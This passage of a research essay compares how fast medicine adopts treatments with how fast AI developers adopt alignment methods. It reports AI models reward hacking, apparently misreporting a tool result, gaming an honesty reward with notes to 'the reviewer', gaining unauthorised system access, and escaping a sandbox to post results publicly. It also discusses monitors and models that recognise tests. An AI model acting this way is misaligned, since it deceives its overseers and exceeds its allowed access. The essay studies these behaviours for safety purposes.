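Doctors were also quicker to start giving steroids than to stop. About 15 percent of patients who weren't on oxygen received them, and that rate didn't change after the trial, despite the sign of possible harm.

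Several things made the rest easy. In June 2020, between 20 and 25 percent of Covid-19 patients in British hospitals were dying, and doctors had no proven way to save them. The drug was familiar and simple to give, and patients had heard about it on the news.

The same drug reached patients in the United States through a different kind of organisation. UPMC, a hospital group based in Pittsburgh, set up a Covid-19 treatment committee in March 2020 and let it change treatment guidelines outside the usual channels. *A learning health system approach to the COVID-19 pandemic* (McCreary, Kip and colleagues, 2022) describes how this worked in 22 hospitals. The committee issued 45 versions of its guideline in little more than a year, and each change took effect on the same day at every site. Software in the patient records steered doctors towards the recommended drug, and local pharmacists reviewed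 every Covid-19 prescription.

Dexamethasone use at UPMC rose steeply around 22 June, when the RECOVERY team posted its paper as a preprint, before peer review. Use didn't rise again when a journal published the reviewed version. The pattern was similar at large teaching hospitals and small community hospitals. At least 80 percent of the patients on oxygen who arrived between mid-June and mid-September received a steroid.

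Of the cases here, this one comes closest to a fair test of whether the number of people deciding affects speed, because the drug, the evidence and the month were the same. UPMC's committee seems to have put it a few months and a few percentage points ahead of Britain, where doctors decided separately. That lead is uncertain because the two studies collected their data differently and UPMC admitted only 859 patients in that period. Whatever its exact size, it is far smaller than the eight-year difference between the stents and the feeding tubes.

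Central control also limited the use of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that was getting a lot of publicity. The committee advised against it outside clinical trials, and its use stayed below 6 percent throughout. If the committee had been wrong about a drug, the same software would have spread the mistake to 22 hospitals in a day.

### Anaesthesia at Harvard

Harvard's hospitals made their change without an emergency. Until the 1960s, anaesthetists monitored patients with a blood pressure cuff, a heart tracing, a stethoscope and their own attention. Islam and Auerbach write in *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety* that many more devices appeared over the next two decades and practice varied widely. Then the malpractice insurer for Harvard's hospitals began to ask whether major accidents were preventable. Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues (1987) write in *From the Literature*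 that those questions led the anaesthesia department to set up a committee on risk.

The result was a set of compulsory minimum standards for nine hospitals, which required staff, for example, to measure blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes. *Is There Minimal Essential Monitoring??*, an article from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, dates their adoption to 25 March 1985 and a revision to 3 July. The department's account, *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (1986), says that its leaders expected resistance and met none. It also describes the standards as affordable and technically achievable everywhere.

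How fast this was depends on when one starts counting. The department moved quickly once the insurer had asked, but the blood pressure cuff was already decades old. The record also covers only the rule, and people don't always follow rules, as hospitals later found with surgical checklists.

The idea then spread to a much larger group. In 1986 the American Society of Anesthesiologists issued national standards, and anaesthetists across the country adopted them almost universally. The pulse oximeter, a clip that measures oxygen in the blood, was just coming into wide use, and some anaesthetists wanted the standards to require it. APSF explains that the society's committee only encouraged its use, to avoid demanding equipment that not every hospital could get. A former president of the society told APSF that, on current trends, American hospitals would have enough oximeters for every operating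 room by the end of 1988. The standards made oximeters compulsory in 1989. Thousands of anaesthetists could comply quickly, partly because each version of the standards required things most of them already had.

### HIV and the American blood supply

In the early 1980s, HIV infected over 12,000 recipients of blood transfusions and more than half of the 16,000 Americans with haemophilia. These numbers come from the Institute of Medicine's *HIV and the Blood Supply* (1995), an inquiry that the US government commissioned. People with haemophilia lack a protein that blood needs to clot. They relied on a concentrate of this protein, which companies made by pooling plasma from thousands of donors, so one infected donor could contaminate a whole batch.

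Few organisations had to act. Four companies supplied the American market with the heat-treated concentrate that eventually solved the problem, and three national bodies, including the Red Cross, represented the blood banks.

On 4 January 1983 the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency that tracks diseases, held a public meeting in Atlanta. Its scientists presented evidence that blood transmitted AIDS. No test for the virus existed because nobody had yet identified it. Many people with AIDS had also had hepatitis B, so the scientists proposed testing all donated blood for hepatitis B antibodies. They also proposed asking male donors whether they had ever had sex with a man.

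The meeting ended without agreement. Nine days later the blood banks' organisations declared that questions about a donor's sexual preference were inappropriate. Advisers to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates blood products, discussed the hepatitis test again in December 1983 and again didn't recommend it. The Institute of Medicine concluded that officials had repeatedly chosen "the least aggressive option that was justifiable". It thought adopting either measure earlier would probably have prevented some infections.

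The drawbacks were certain and immediate. Each hepatitis test cost about $3, or about $42 million a year at the 1993 level of 14 million American donations. The blood banks also expected to lose more than 5 percent of their volunteer donors and feared shortages. They saw donors as generous people who should not be insulted with personal questions. Gay organisations objected to the questions as discrimination.

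People disagreed about the benefit of the hepatitis test. The CDC expected it to catch 90 percent of donors with AIDS, while other studies suggested 25 to 40 percent. The Institute of Medicine explains that those figures were bound to be lower because they came from groups in which only some people carried HIV. But the CDC hadn't published the data behind its own figure, and nobody organised a study to settle the question. In early 1985, the CDC published a good study that found the test caught 62 percent. Some people also distrusted the CDC. A Red Cross memo from January 1983 claimed that the agency needed a major epidemic to justify its existence.

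Above all, the harm was not yet visible. Most officials believed that AIDS appeared about a year after infection, or two to three years at most, but it could take much longer. In June 1983 the blood banks' organisations put the risk at one case per million patients transfused. About four million Americans received transfusions each year, so that would mean about four cases a year.

When an illness has a long incubation period, the number of people who have fallen ill can be far smaller than the number infected. Suppose that the total number of people infected doubles every year and that everyone falls ill exactly five years after infection. The people who have fallen ill so far are those who were infected at least five years ago, so the total number of infections is 2⁵, or 32, times as large. Someone who assumes a one-year incubation period will only double the count. In January 1984 the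 CDC knew of 31 AIDS cases from transfusions, which would imply 62 infections if incubation took one year and 992 if it took five. The real epidemic was less regular, but assuming too short an incubation period still led to an underestimate.

The makers of clotting factor had a different remedy, which was to kill the viruses by heating the concentrate. They had started working on this before AIDS appeared, to prevent hepatitis. A German company, Behringwerke, began its studies in 1977 and had a licensed product by May 1981. But Behringwerke estimated that heating destroyed about half of the clotting protein, and its American competitors put the loss at 90 percent or more. The product cost about ten times as much as ordinary concentrate, and in 1981 there was enough for only about 50 patients. Doctors also worried that heated protein might provoke an immune reaction that made patients harder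 to treat.

The first American company received its licence in March 1983, nearly two years after Behringwerke, and by February 1984 all four had one. The FDA reviewed most of the applications in roughly a year or less, so most of the delay had come earlier. Doctors, companies and regulators had all regarded hepatitis as an acceptable risk of an excellent treatment, and nobody pressed the companies to hurry. The Institute of Medicine judged that the companies could have had heat treatment before 1980, which would have prevented many of the HIV infections.

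Rivalry between the companies slowed their heating experiments but sped up donor screening. They told one another almost nothing about the experiments, partly to protect a competitive advantage and partly because antitrust law discouraged such contacts. But when one of them, Alpha Therapeutics, began to turn away high-risk plasma donors in December 1982, the others did the same within months. Customers could see this change, unlike the results of laboratory work, and the Institute of Medicine suggests that the other companies may not have wanted their products to look less safe than Alpha's.

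The blood banks also moved quickly in the end. In March 1985 the FDA licensed a direct test for HIV, and the banks began using it that month.

### Why some changes were fast

The blood banks refused one test for two years but adopted another at once. The plasma companies copied each other's donor screening but kept their research on heating secret. English hospitals readily adopted stents but neglected nose tubes. In each case the same deciders handled both changes, so the number of deciders can't explain the difference in speed.

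The speed of feedback explains a good deal of how fast medicine changed. Doctors could see within a month whether a patient on dexamethasone or with a stent had survived, but nobody could tell for years whether a bag of blood had carried HIV. Who bore the cost also mattered. Dexamethasone cost hospitals almost nothing, while heat treatment destroyed a large part of the companies' product. People also moved faster when they accepted the evidence, as they did for the direct HIV test but not for the hepatitis test.

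Authority also mattered, because "few deciders" can mean the leaders of one organisation or several separate organisations. UPMC and the Harvard department were each a single organisation whose leaders could give an order. The blood industry was a handful of separate organisations, and the Institute of Medicine found that no person or agency could coordinate them. A single frontier developer resembles UPMC, because its leaders can put a method into every product once they want to. Five frontier developers together are more like the blood industry. They are rivals that keep their research to themselves, and nobody is in charge of them all.

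Having few deciders may still prevent the longest delays. The delay lasted about two years in the blood industry and eight for feeding tubes. But two years was too long when the danger was AIDS. According to the Institute of Medicine, reported cases in the United States rose from 1,200 in March 1983 to 10,000 in May 1985. A developer that releases a new model every two months would release twelve in two years.

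A few famous cases can't show how much each of these factors matters. In the pandemic nearly all of them favoured speed at once, so their effects can't be separated. The people who ran UPMC's response and those who wrote Harvard's standards were also describing their own successes, whereas the government ordered the blood inquiry because thousands of people had caught a fatal disease. When a few deciders were slow and nothing terrible happened, probably nobody wrote a report. The evidence is enough to reject the rule that change is always fast when few people decide, but not to estimate how often it is.

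A forecast of which alignment methods will be adopted should therefore consider the nature of the method at least as carefully as the number of companies. A filter that stops a chatbot from insulting its users costs little and shows results within days, so developers will probably adopt it about as readily as British doctors adopted dexamethasone. A method that slows a model down to prevent a kind of deception nobody has yet seen in practice is more like the hepatitis test. The developer loses speed immediately, experts disagree about how well the method works, and years may pass before anyone knows whether it was needed.

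## How long alignment methods took to reach production models

AI developers have left a much shorter record than English hospitals, and they wrote most of it themselves. The most useful part is the system card, a report that a developer publishes with a new model to describe the model's training and testing. Matching system cards and launch announcements to research papers gives approximate adoption lags for seven alignment methods, measured from a method's first publication to its first documented use on a production model (one that people use, rather than an experimental one). The longest lag is more than four years, and the shortest is negative because the method's documented use came before its publication.

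### Human feedback, constitutions and written rules

In learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a model's outputs. A second model learns to predict which output they will prefer, and developers then train the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published the method in June 2017, after trying it on simulated robots and video games. In January 2022, four years and seven months later, OpenAI made its InstructGPT models, trained with human feedback, the default in its programming interface.

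For the first three years of that delay, OpenAI had no commercial language model to use the method on, so the delay is less like those in medicine than it looks. The lag was 19 months from June 2020, when OpenAI opened the interface, and by the end of that period some customers had been testing early versions for over a year.

Constitutional AI replaces much of the human judgement with a written list of principles. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers using the principles, and an AI model then judges which of two answers fits them better. Anthropic published the method in December 2022 and launched Claude, trained with it, in March 2023. Selected partners had tried Claude before the launch, so the method took at most three months to get from publication to users.

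Deliberative alignment, which trains models to reason about safety rules, was already in production when it was published. OpenAI described the method in December 2024 and said it had already used it on its o1 model. The full version of o1 had come out earlier that month, and a preview in September.

The first two methods are still in use. Anthropic's *System Cards* for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) and Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) both list human and AI feedback among the models' training techniques. These methods also had a commercial advantage that many safety methods lack, because a model that follows instructions is a better product. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* credits applied alignment research with helping to bring OpenAI's and Anthropic's products to prominence.

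### Inoculation prompting

Developers train models on tasks that a computer can score, such as writing a program that passes tests. A model can learn to cheat on these tasks, for instance by writing code that returns the expected answers without solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking. The obvious remedy is better scoring, but that can be expensive or impossible.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, studied an easier remedy. During training, they added an instruction that asked for the cheating, such as "hard-code the solution to pass the tests", and they left it out when they tested the model afterwards. They argue that a model that already cheats on request doesn't have to change to cheat in training, so it doesn't pick up cheating as a general habit.

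The paper on inoculation prompting appeared in October 2025. In November, Anthropic disclosed in the Opus 4.5 system card that it had been using the method on "a significant subset" of its coding environments (training tasks together with their scoring) since it trained Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Those models came out in May 2025, so Anthropic was using the method at least four months before the paper appeared.

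Wichers and colleagues tested the method only on supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates written examples. They left reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards by trial and error, to future work, though Azarbal and colleagues were testing the method there at about the same time. Anthropic had by then been using it in reinforcement learning for months, which readers could not have worked out from the Wichers paper. Two of that paper's authors worked at Anthropic, and the two lead authors were on its fellowship programme.

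Measuring the time from when the problem appeared may be more informative. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude Sonnet 3.7 was prone to reward hacking, which the company didn't detect until late in training. That model came out in February 2025, three months before Claude 4. If this reward hacking prompted the new method, Anthropic went from problem to remedy in one model generation.

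### Reading a model's activations

The other recent methods are for checking a model during or after training. When a language model processes text, it produces activations, which are long lists of numbers at each stage of the computation. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers mean.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that breaks a model's activations down into features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas, such as deception. In autumn 2023, two groups, one of them at Anthropic, published work applying sparse autoencoders to language models. By November 2025, Anthropic was using such features to audit Opus 4.5, for example to examine cases where the model had left out information the user should have had.

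Two years is a long time for a tool that the company had helped to develop, but as with human feedback, there was nowhere to use it for much of that time. Steen, Le and colleagues (2026) report that Claude 4 was the first model family for which Anthropic ran a live alignment assessment during training. Interpretability researchers with a working tool therefore had no such assessment to contribute to before the spring of 2025.

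Persona vectors came into use faster. To find them, researchers prompt a model to act out different personalities and compare its activations, which gives a direction in activation space for each trait. The paper introducing them is from July 2025, and Anthropic lists the technique among its tools in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

The activation oracle was the fastest of the three. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain English. In one test, the other model had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it, and the oracle could sometimes name the word from the activations. Training an oracle for a model with 70 billion parameters took 90 hours on a high-end chip, which is very little computing for a frontier developer.

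The paper appeared in mid-December 2025. By 6 February 2026, about seven weeks later, Anthropic had published the system card for Opus 4.6, which describes several investigations that used an activation oracle. In one of them, a software tool returned a wrong answer, 492, but Opus 4.6 reported that the tool had returned the correct answer, 491. Anthropic investigated whether this was a lie. Another technique suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and had simply repeated it. But when researchers applied the oracle to the activations just after the false report, its output included "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response."

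The impressive figure of seven weeks depends partly on what one counts. Four of the paper's eleven authors worked at Anthropic, and the experiments included Claude Haiku 3.5, whose weights are not public, so the company knew about the method well before December. Anthropic also changed the method, training its version to write a free-form description of an activation instead of answering specific questions as the published version does. By April it had renamed the technique "activation verbalizer" to mark the difference. Karvonen and colleagues were building on LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues had introduced in 2024. Counting from LatentQA, the idea took more than a year to reach a production model.

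### The dates together

| Method | First publication | First documented production use | Interval | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | June 2017 | January 2022, training of InstructGPT | 4 years 7 months | OpenAI and DeepMind |
| Constitutional AI | December 2022 | March 2023, training of Claude | 3 months at most | Anthropic |
| Sparse autoencoders for language models | Autumn 2023 | By November 2025, audit of Claude Opus 4.5 | About 2 years | Anthropic and, separately, outside researchers |
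| Deliberative alignment | December 2024 | September to December 2024, training of o1 | Zero to minus 3 months | OpenAI |
| Persona vectors | July 2025 | By April 2026, audit of Claude Mythos Preview | 9 months at most | Anthropic with outside researchers |
| Inoculation prompting | October 2025 | By May 2025, training of Claude 4 | Minus 4 months or more | Anthropic with outside researchers |
| Activation oracles | December 2025 | By February 2026, audit of Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 weeks | Mostly outside researchers, with Anthropic |

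The median time for an alignment method to reach a production model is three months. That counts only to the method's first use on one model, while medicine's seventeen years run until half of patients are getting a treatment, so comparing the two would be wrong. A fair medical equivalent would be the time until the first hospital tried the treatment.

In the two longest lags, the method existed before the company had a product or procedure that could use it, and most of the delay was spent waiting for one. Activation oracles, by contrast, arrived when Anthropic was already auditing each new model with interpretability tools and only had to add one more. British hospitals were in the same position with dexamethasone, which they already stocked when the trial results came out. So a forecaster should ask whether the developer already does the kind of work that the new method improves. A better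 audit tool may take weeks to adopt, while a method that needs a new pipeline stage or a new team could take years, even at a company that wants it.

The table doesn't show how long a developer takes to adopt a method it had no part in inventing, because in every row the inventors include someone at the adopting company. Outsiders did much of the work on the two newest methods, but through fellowships and joint projects that gave them colleagues inside Anthropic. Such collaboration seems to be fairly new. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, whose sample of papers ends in March 2025, found surprisingly little co-authorship between the leading companies and universities, although researchers often moved from one to the other.

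### Why a lag can be negative

In medicine, adoption lag is measured from publication because that is when a treatment becomes available to most doctors. An AI developer can use its own methods before publishing them, and may never publish them. Medicine has similar cases, such as the English hospitals that began treating varicose veins with lasers before the trial that favoured lasers had reported its results. But those hospitals were acting ahead of the evidence, while a developer may have plenty of evidence that nobody else has seen.

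Labs sometimes publish a method late because writing a paper takes time, or because the method may be worth more while rivals don't have it. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* found that Google DeepMind's publications fell particularly steeply between 2023 and 2024, and cites reporting that the company might be holding research back for competitive reasons. In other cases, the researchers don't yet understand what they are doing. Steen and colleagues recall that after Claude 4 it was clear that Anthropic's safety training had to improve, but the cause of the failures was not clear at first, and the public account came the following year.

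A company can also use a method for years without publishing anything about it. *Real-World Gaps* counted only four papers on moderation and filtering in its sample, even though developers use both widely. Without a publication date, a method's lag can't be measured, so it can't appear in a table like the one above, however quickly the company adopted it.

The companies concentrate on alignment and testing, which mostly concern a model before its release, and so publish little on other subjects. About 4 percent of their papers on generative AI dealt with high-risk uses and harms such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, compared with 6 percent of the universities' papers. After adjusting for shared authorship, the companies had produced nine papers on medical settings and six on behavioural problems such as flattery and persuasion. None of those six was about addiction or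 users forming relationships with chatbots.

These counts are rough because the researchers searched titles and abstracts for keywords and had an AI model do much of the sorting. Their data also lacks the final version of OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which had about 13,000 citations and is the main source for the first row of the table. Still, the gap is wide enough to matter for forecasts. If a company invents methods mostly for the stages before release, those are the stages where its lag can be zero. Methods for harms that emerge in use may have to come from outside the company, and the table has no example of that.

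### How quickly a developer can act

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each stopped or reversed some of their own work for safety reasons, which suggests how fast a single company can move when its leaders decide to.

In February, while training Mythos Preview with reinforcement learning, Anthropic staff noticed that the model was addressing notes in its code to "the reviewer", even on tasks that had never mentioned one. It was also adding a lot of disclaimers to its answers, which earned it a reward intended for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, resumed from a copy of the model from before the behaviour began, and changed the environments so that the model wouldn't learn it again.

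In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for roughly a month. Staff had been creating environments faster than anyone could check them, and some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning. During the freeze the company rebuilt the underlying software and the review process. It also flagged more than 10 percent of the environments then in use, which had to be fixed before they could be used again.

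On 30 July Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security testing. A few days later the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another incident from its own tests. Anthropic paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its internal ones, and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. By 31 August it had resumed most of the training and was running a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to break out of a test environment before the action takes effect.

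OpenAI had a similar experience with a model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one case, the model was told to post results only to Slack, which the company uses for messaging. It spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment it was supposed to stay in, and then posted the results on a public website. OpenAI reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) that it paused internal access after incidents like this one. It then built new tests from the incidents, and a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can halt a session. Earlier monitoring had mostly looked at single actions. OpenAI used this new safeguard before announcing it, and limited access had been back for several weeks by the time of the announcement.

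No hospital system, except possibly UPMC in the pandemic, could rebuild its procedures this quickly. But all of these decisions followed failures that staff had seen, and none involved adopting a method that someone else had published. They show how fast a company moves after a failure, but the same company can overlook a problem before one. From April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. In this effort, Anthropic overlooked evaluations, especially those that other organisations ran. Many of these evaluations relied on a single layer of protection until July, when it failed.

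Anthropic's handling of reward hacking shows how much the difficulty of a remedy affects how soon it is adopted. Adding a sentence to the training prompts took one model generation. The company filtered and repaired faulty environments throughout, but stopped to overhaul them only in April 2026, fourteen months after releasing Sonnet 3.7. A month without changes to the training environments is disruptive, and few people would have proposed it while smaller repairs seemed to be enough.

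Acting fast on one safeguard can also delay another. In May 2026, Anthropic postponed the first phase of a security project from 15 May to 30 September because it wanted the same resources for a different security goal. The project was to explore running its most important systems on isolated networks. Anthropic had not decided against the project, just as a doctor with 2,500 patients may leave out recommended care for lack of time rather than because they disagree with it.

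### Two months against seven and a half years

The example in the section on diffusion theory assumed a developer that releases a model every two months, which is close to Anthropic's actual pace. From Opus 4 in May 2025 to Opus 4.8 a year later, Anthropic released seven large models, or one every 62 days on average. Opus 4.1 came out in August 2025 (Anthropic, *System Card Addendum*, 2025), Opus 4.5 on 24 November and Opus 4.6 by 6 February 2026. The risk report on Mythos Preview is dated 7 April (Anthropic, 2026), and the system card for Opus 4.8 is dated 28 May (Anthropic, 2026). The gaps between the last four dates are 74, 60 and 51 days, but some of the real intervals were shorter because Anthropic also released Opus 4.7.

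At that pace, Anthropic would release about 45 models in the 7.5 years that Morris and colleagues give for a drug to go from clinical testing to American approval, and more during the laboratory work that comes before. Even the first Covid-19 vaccine took about eleven months to go from the virus's genetic sequence to authorisation, enough time for five releases.

The interval between releases is shorter than the time needed to develop a model, because a company works on several at once. Anthropic trained both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on public web data up to May 2025, six months before it released the first and nearly nine months before it released the second. A method for the last stages of training, such as inoculation prompting, can probably go into the next model, but one that changes the first stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, may have to wait for several releases.

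Short intervals leave little time for testing. The UK AI Security Institute spent eight days testing an early version of Opus 4.5 and three working days testing Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, which also tests models for developers, got its first version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January, less than two weeks before the release. Apollo saw no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model's output mentioned being tested so often that the results meant little. Better experiments would have taken too long, so Apollo gave no formal assessment. Anthropic reported the inconclusive result and released the model, whereas a drug company in that position would have to run another trial.

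Capabilities also grow between releases. METR, an evaluation organisation, tracks the length of the software tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. In November 2026 it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows by nearly half in the two months between Anthropic's releases. It would grow by about a third in the seven weeks that activation oracles took to reach an audit. Over nine months, the longest that persona vectors could have taken, it would increase to more than five times its starting value. The developer has to test again whether a method still works on the more capable model.

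### Research chosen for early use

Some of the companies' researchers have responded by choosing projects they expect to be useful sooner. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on a long-term effort to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. In the year before the update, the team shifted towards work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside some basic research into how models think.

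Anthropic wants to know why its models have misbehaved in real incidents and needs ways to catch such behaviour during training and use. Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so a monitor that reads only their text may miss more. Lindsey cites tests on Claude Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that suggest this.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, posted by Smith and seven co-authors on 1 December 2025, describes a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems that directly obstruct safe AI. Two companies reaching the same conclusion is better evidence of a trend than one, but their researchers follow each other's work closely and may not have decided independently.

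Eighteen months is a short time for a research project, but a lab that releases a model every two months will release nine in that time. The project's results have to work on the ninth model. If METR's trend holds, that model will complete tasks 32 times as long as today's models can.

The shift toward near-term projects will probably shorten measured lags even if nobody adopts anything faster. When a team drops projects that might have been useful in five years, the papers it still publishes are the ones closest to use, so the average lag falls. The methods that needed five years don't get invented unless someone else invents them. If lags fell from two years to two months, a forecaster who credited companies' greater willingness to adopt methods would be overlooking the part of the drop that came from the choice of projects.

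### Methods that left no record

The table's most serious weakness is that it includes only methods that a developer used. Suppose researchers publish 20 methods in a year, and developers adopt four of them within two months and never use the other 16. A table of adopted methods would show a lag of two months, even though developers would most likely never use the next method published.

Schmidtke and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of English surgery by starting with the trials and then looking at what hospitals did. This let them find three trials whose results hospitals didn't follow. Researchers could do the same for alignment. Wichers and colleagues, for instance, mention three other lines of work on controlling what a model learns from its training data, by Chen, Cloud and Casademunt and their respective colleagues. Researchers could take every such method from a given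 year and ask each developer which it had tried, used or rejected. They can answer this sort of question about hospitals from billing records, without anyone's cooperation, but AI developers would have to agree to answer.

Five of the seven rows also come from Anthropic, and the other two from OpenAI. Anthropic publishes unusually long system cards and often names the research behind a technique. Google DeepMind appears in the table only for helping to invent learning from human feedback, which probably reflects what it publishes more than what it does. The dates don't show how much of a company's work a method covers. For example, "a significant subset" of coding environments might be a fifth of them or nearly all.

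Using a method in an audit is also a smaller commitment than using it in training. Inoculation prompting changed Claude 4 itself, while the activation oracle gave Anthropic information about Opus 4.6. Researchers can ignore a misleading answer from an audit tool without making the model worse, but a bad training method can damage the model, which is a reason for companies to take longer to adopt one. Training methods still have some of the shortest lags in the table, but companies had tested those particular methods privately before publishing them.

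Monitoring during training falls between the two. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used features from a sparse autoencoder to search samples of training transcripts for signs of deception and other problems, at a larger scale than it had tried before. It sometimes corrected the problems it found, but it never used the features directly to reward or penalise the model. Sparse autoencoders went from a paper in 2023 to an audit in 2025 and large-scale monitoring in 2026, but they have still not become a training method.

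Companies seldom announce that they have stopped using a method, but Anthropic did so in the October 2026 update to its published safety goals. It had tried checking a representative sample of its training data and rewards against Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave. The check found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, so Anthropic no longer runs it routinely. That was a sensible reason to stop, and a later repeat again found nothing. If the update hadn't mentioned this, an outsider would have kept counting the check among the methods in use.

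## Trial outcomes in medicine and tests on AI models

When a check finds nothing new, as Anthropic's check of its training data did, there may be no problem, or there may be one that the check cannot detect. Anyone deciding whether to adopt an alignment method has to judge which is true, usually from tests alone. Doctors face the same uncertainty about a single patient, but for many treatments they can look up a trial that recorded how many patients died.

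### Randomised trials and hard endpoints

A randomised trial assigns patients to treatment at random. If the trial is large enough, the treated and untreated groups will be about equal in age, severity of illness, and even traits that nobody thought to measure. If fewer of the treated patients die, either the treatment or luck explains the difference, and a statistician can calculate how large a difference luck could explain. Death is a hard endpoint because it matters in itself and doctors rarely disagree about whether it has happened. The RECOVERY trial gave British doctors this kind of result for dexamethasone.

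A developer can easily imitate the randomised comparison in a medical trial by training two copies of one model, one with the new method and one without. Measuring the endpoint, the outcome a trial tracks, is harder. Testers can count cases of flattery or false medical advice, but they cannot count deception they fail to notice, and nobody could allow disasters to happen just to count them.

Detecting a reduction in rare failures also requires very large trials. If a model fails in one run out of 10,000 and a new method would halve that rate, a tester would need about 470,000 runs of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual significance level. A company can afford that many short conversations, but not that many day-long tasks.

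### Zero failures in n runs

Many tests don't find the failure they look for. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI lab, and confirmed no cases. How much such a result proves depends first on the number of runs.

If each run fails with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5 percent:

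(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. After 300 clean runs, a tester can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 percent, and after 1,000 that it is below 0.3 percent. A model that handles ten million tasks a day would still fail 30,000 times a day at a 0.3 percent failure rate. Ruling out a rate above one in a million at the same confidence level takes about three million clean runs.

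The bound also assumes that the runs are independent, that the grader recognises every failure, and that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. It gets much looser when one of these assumptions is wrong:

| What is true of the 1,000 clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate in use |
|---|---|
| All the assumptions hold | 0.3% |
| The grader misses half of all failures | 0.6% |
| The model suspects a test in 96% of runs, and never misbehaves in those | 7.5% |
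| They are 100 repeats of each of 10 scenarios, and repeats always agree | 26% |
| The model recognises every test and never misbehaves in one | None |

In the last row, the tester learns nothing about real use, and a million more runs wouldn't help.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to work on the safety research that Souly and colleagues gave them. A model that refuses a task has no opportunity to sabotage it, so refusals shouldn't count towards the sample size, n.

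### The heart drugs that passed their test

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is medicine's standard warning about measuring the wrong thing. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors were more likely to die suddenly if they had many premature ventricular beats (extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers). The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed these beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect them to save lives.

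A pilot study with 500 patients finished in July 1986. According to the registry record that Veeva reproduces, it showed that a large trial was feasible, but it was too small to show whether any of the drugs affected deaths. Enrolment in CAST began in June 1987. The investigators first gave patients the drugs openly and, according to 2 Minute Medicine, looked for those in whom at least one drug suppressed the arrhythmia by 80 to 90 percent. They then randomly assigned these patients to continue on a drug or get a placebo. By the measure doctors were using, the drugs had therefore already worked in the patients who entered the comparison.

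The investigators stopped the two drugs early, in 1989, when 56 of 730 patients taking them had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. In the final count, reported by NEJM Journal Watch, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3 percent) and 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5 percent) had died after an average of ten months. That is one extra death for about every 21 patients treated. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

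Doctors could hardly have discovered in ordinary practice that the drugs were killing people. ACC's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) reports that 93 percent of patients on the drugs went a year without a cardiac arrest or a death from arrhythmia, compared with 96 percent on placebo. A doctor with 100 such patients would have seen seven of these events instead of four, and would have had no reason to blame the treatment. Fainting and other non-fatal events were equally common in both groups, so they wouldn't have alerted doctors either. When the investigators published their final analysis, they still couldn't explain how the drugs had killed people.

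Premature beats were a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters. A surrogate can mislead if it is only a symptom, since removing a symptom leaves the disease in place. It can also mislead if the treatment does harm in a way the measurement doesn't capture. Some surrogates are reliable, but doctors need trials that measure the outcome itself to find out which. They trust blood pressure because many such trials have shown that drugs which lower it also prevent strokes. Alignment researchers have no such trials with which to check their own surrogates.

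Trials with hard endpoints have also found unexpected benefits. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* credits them with the widespread use of beta-blockers in heart failure. But CAST enrolled only people who had recently had a heart attack, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors went too far in applying CAST's result to other kinds of heart disease.

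### Training a model on scenarios like the test

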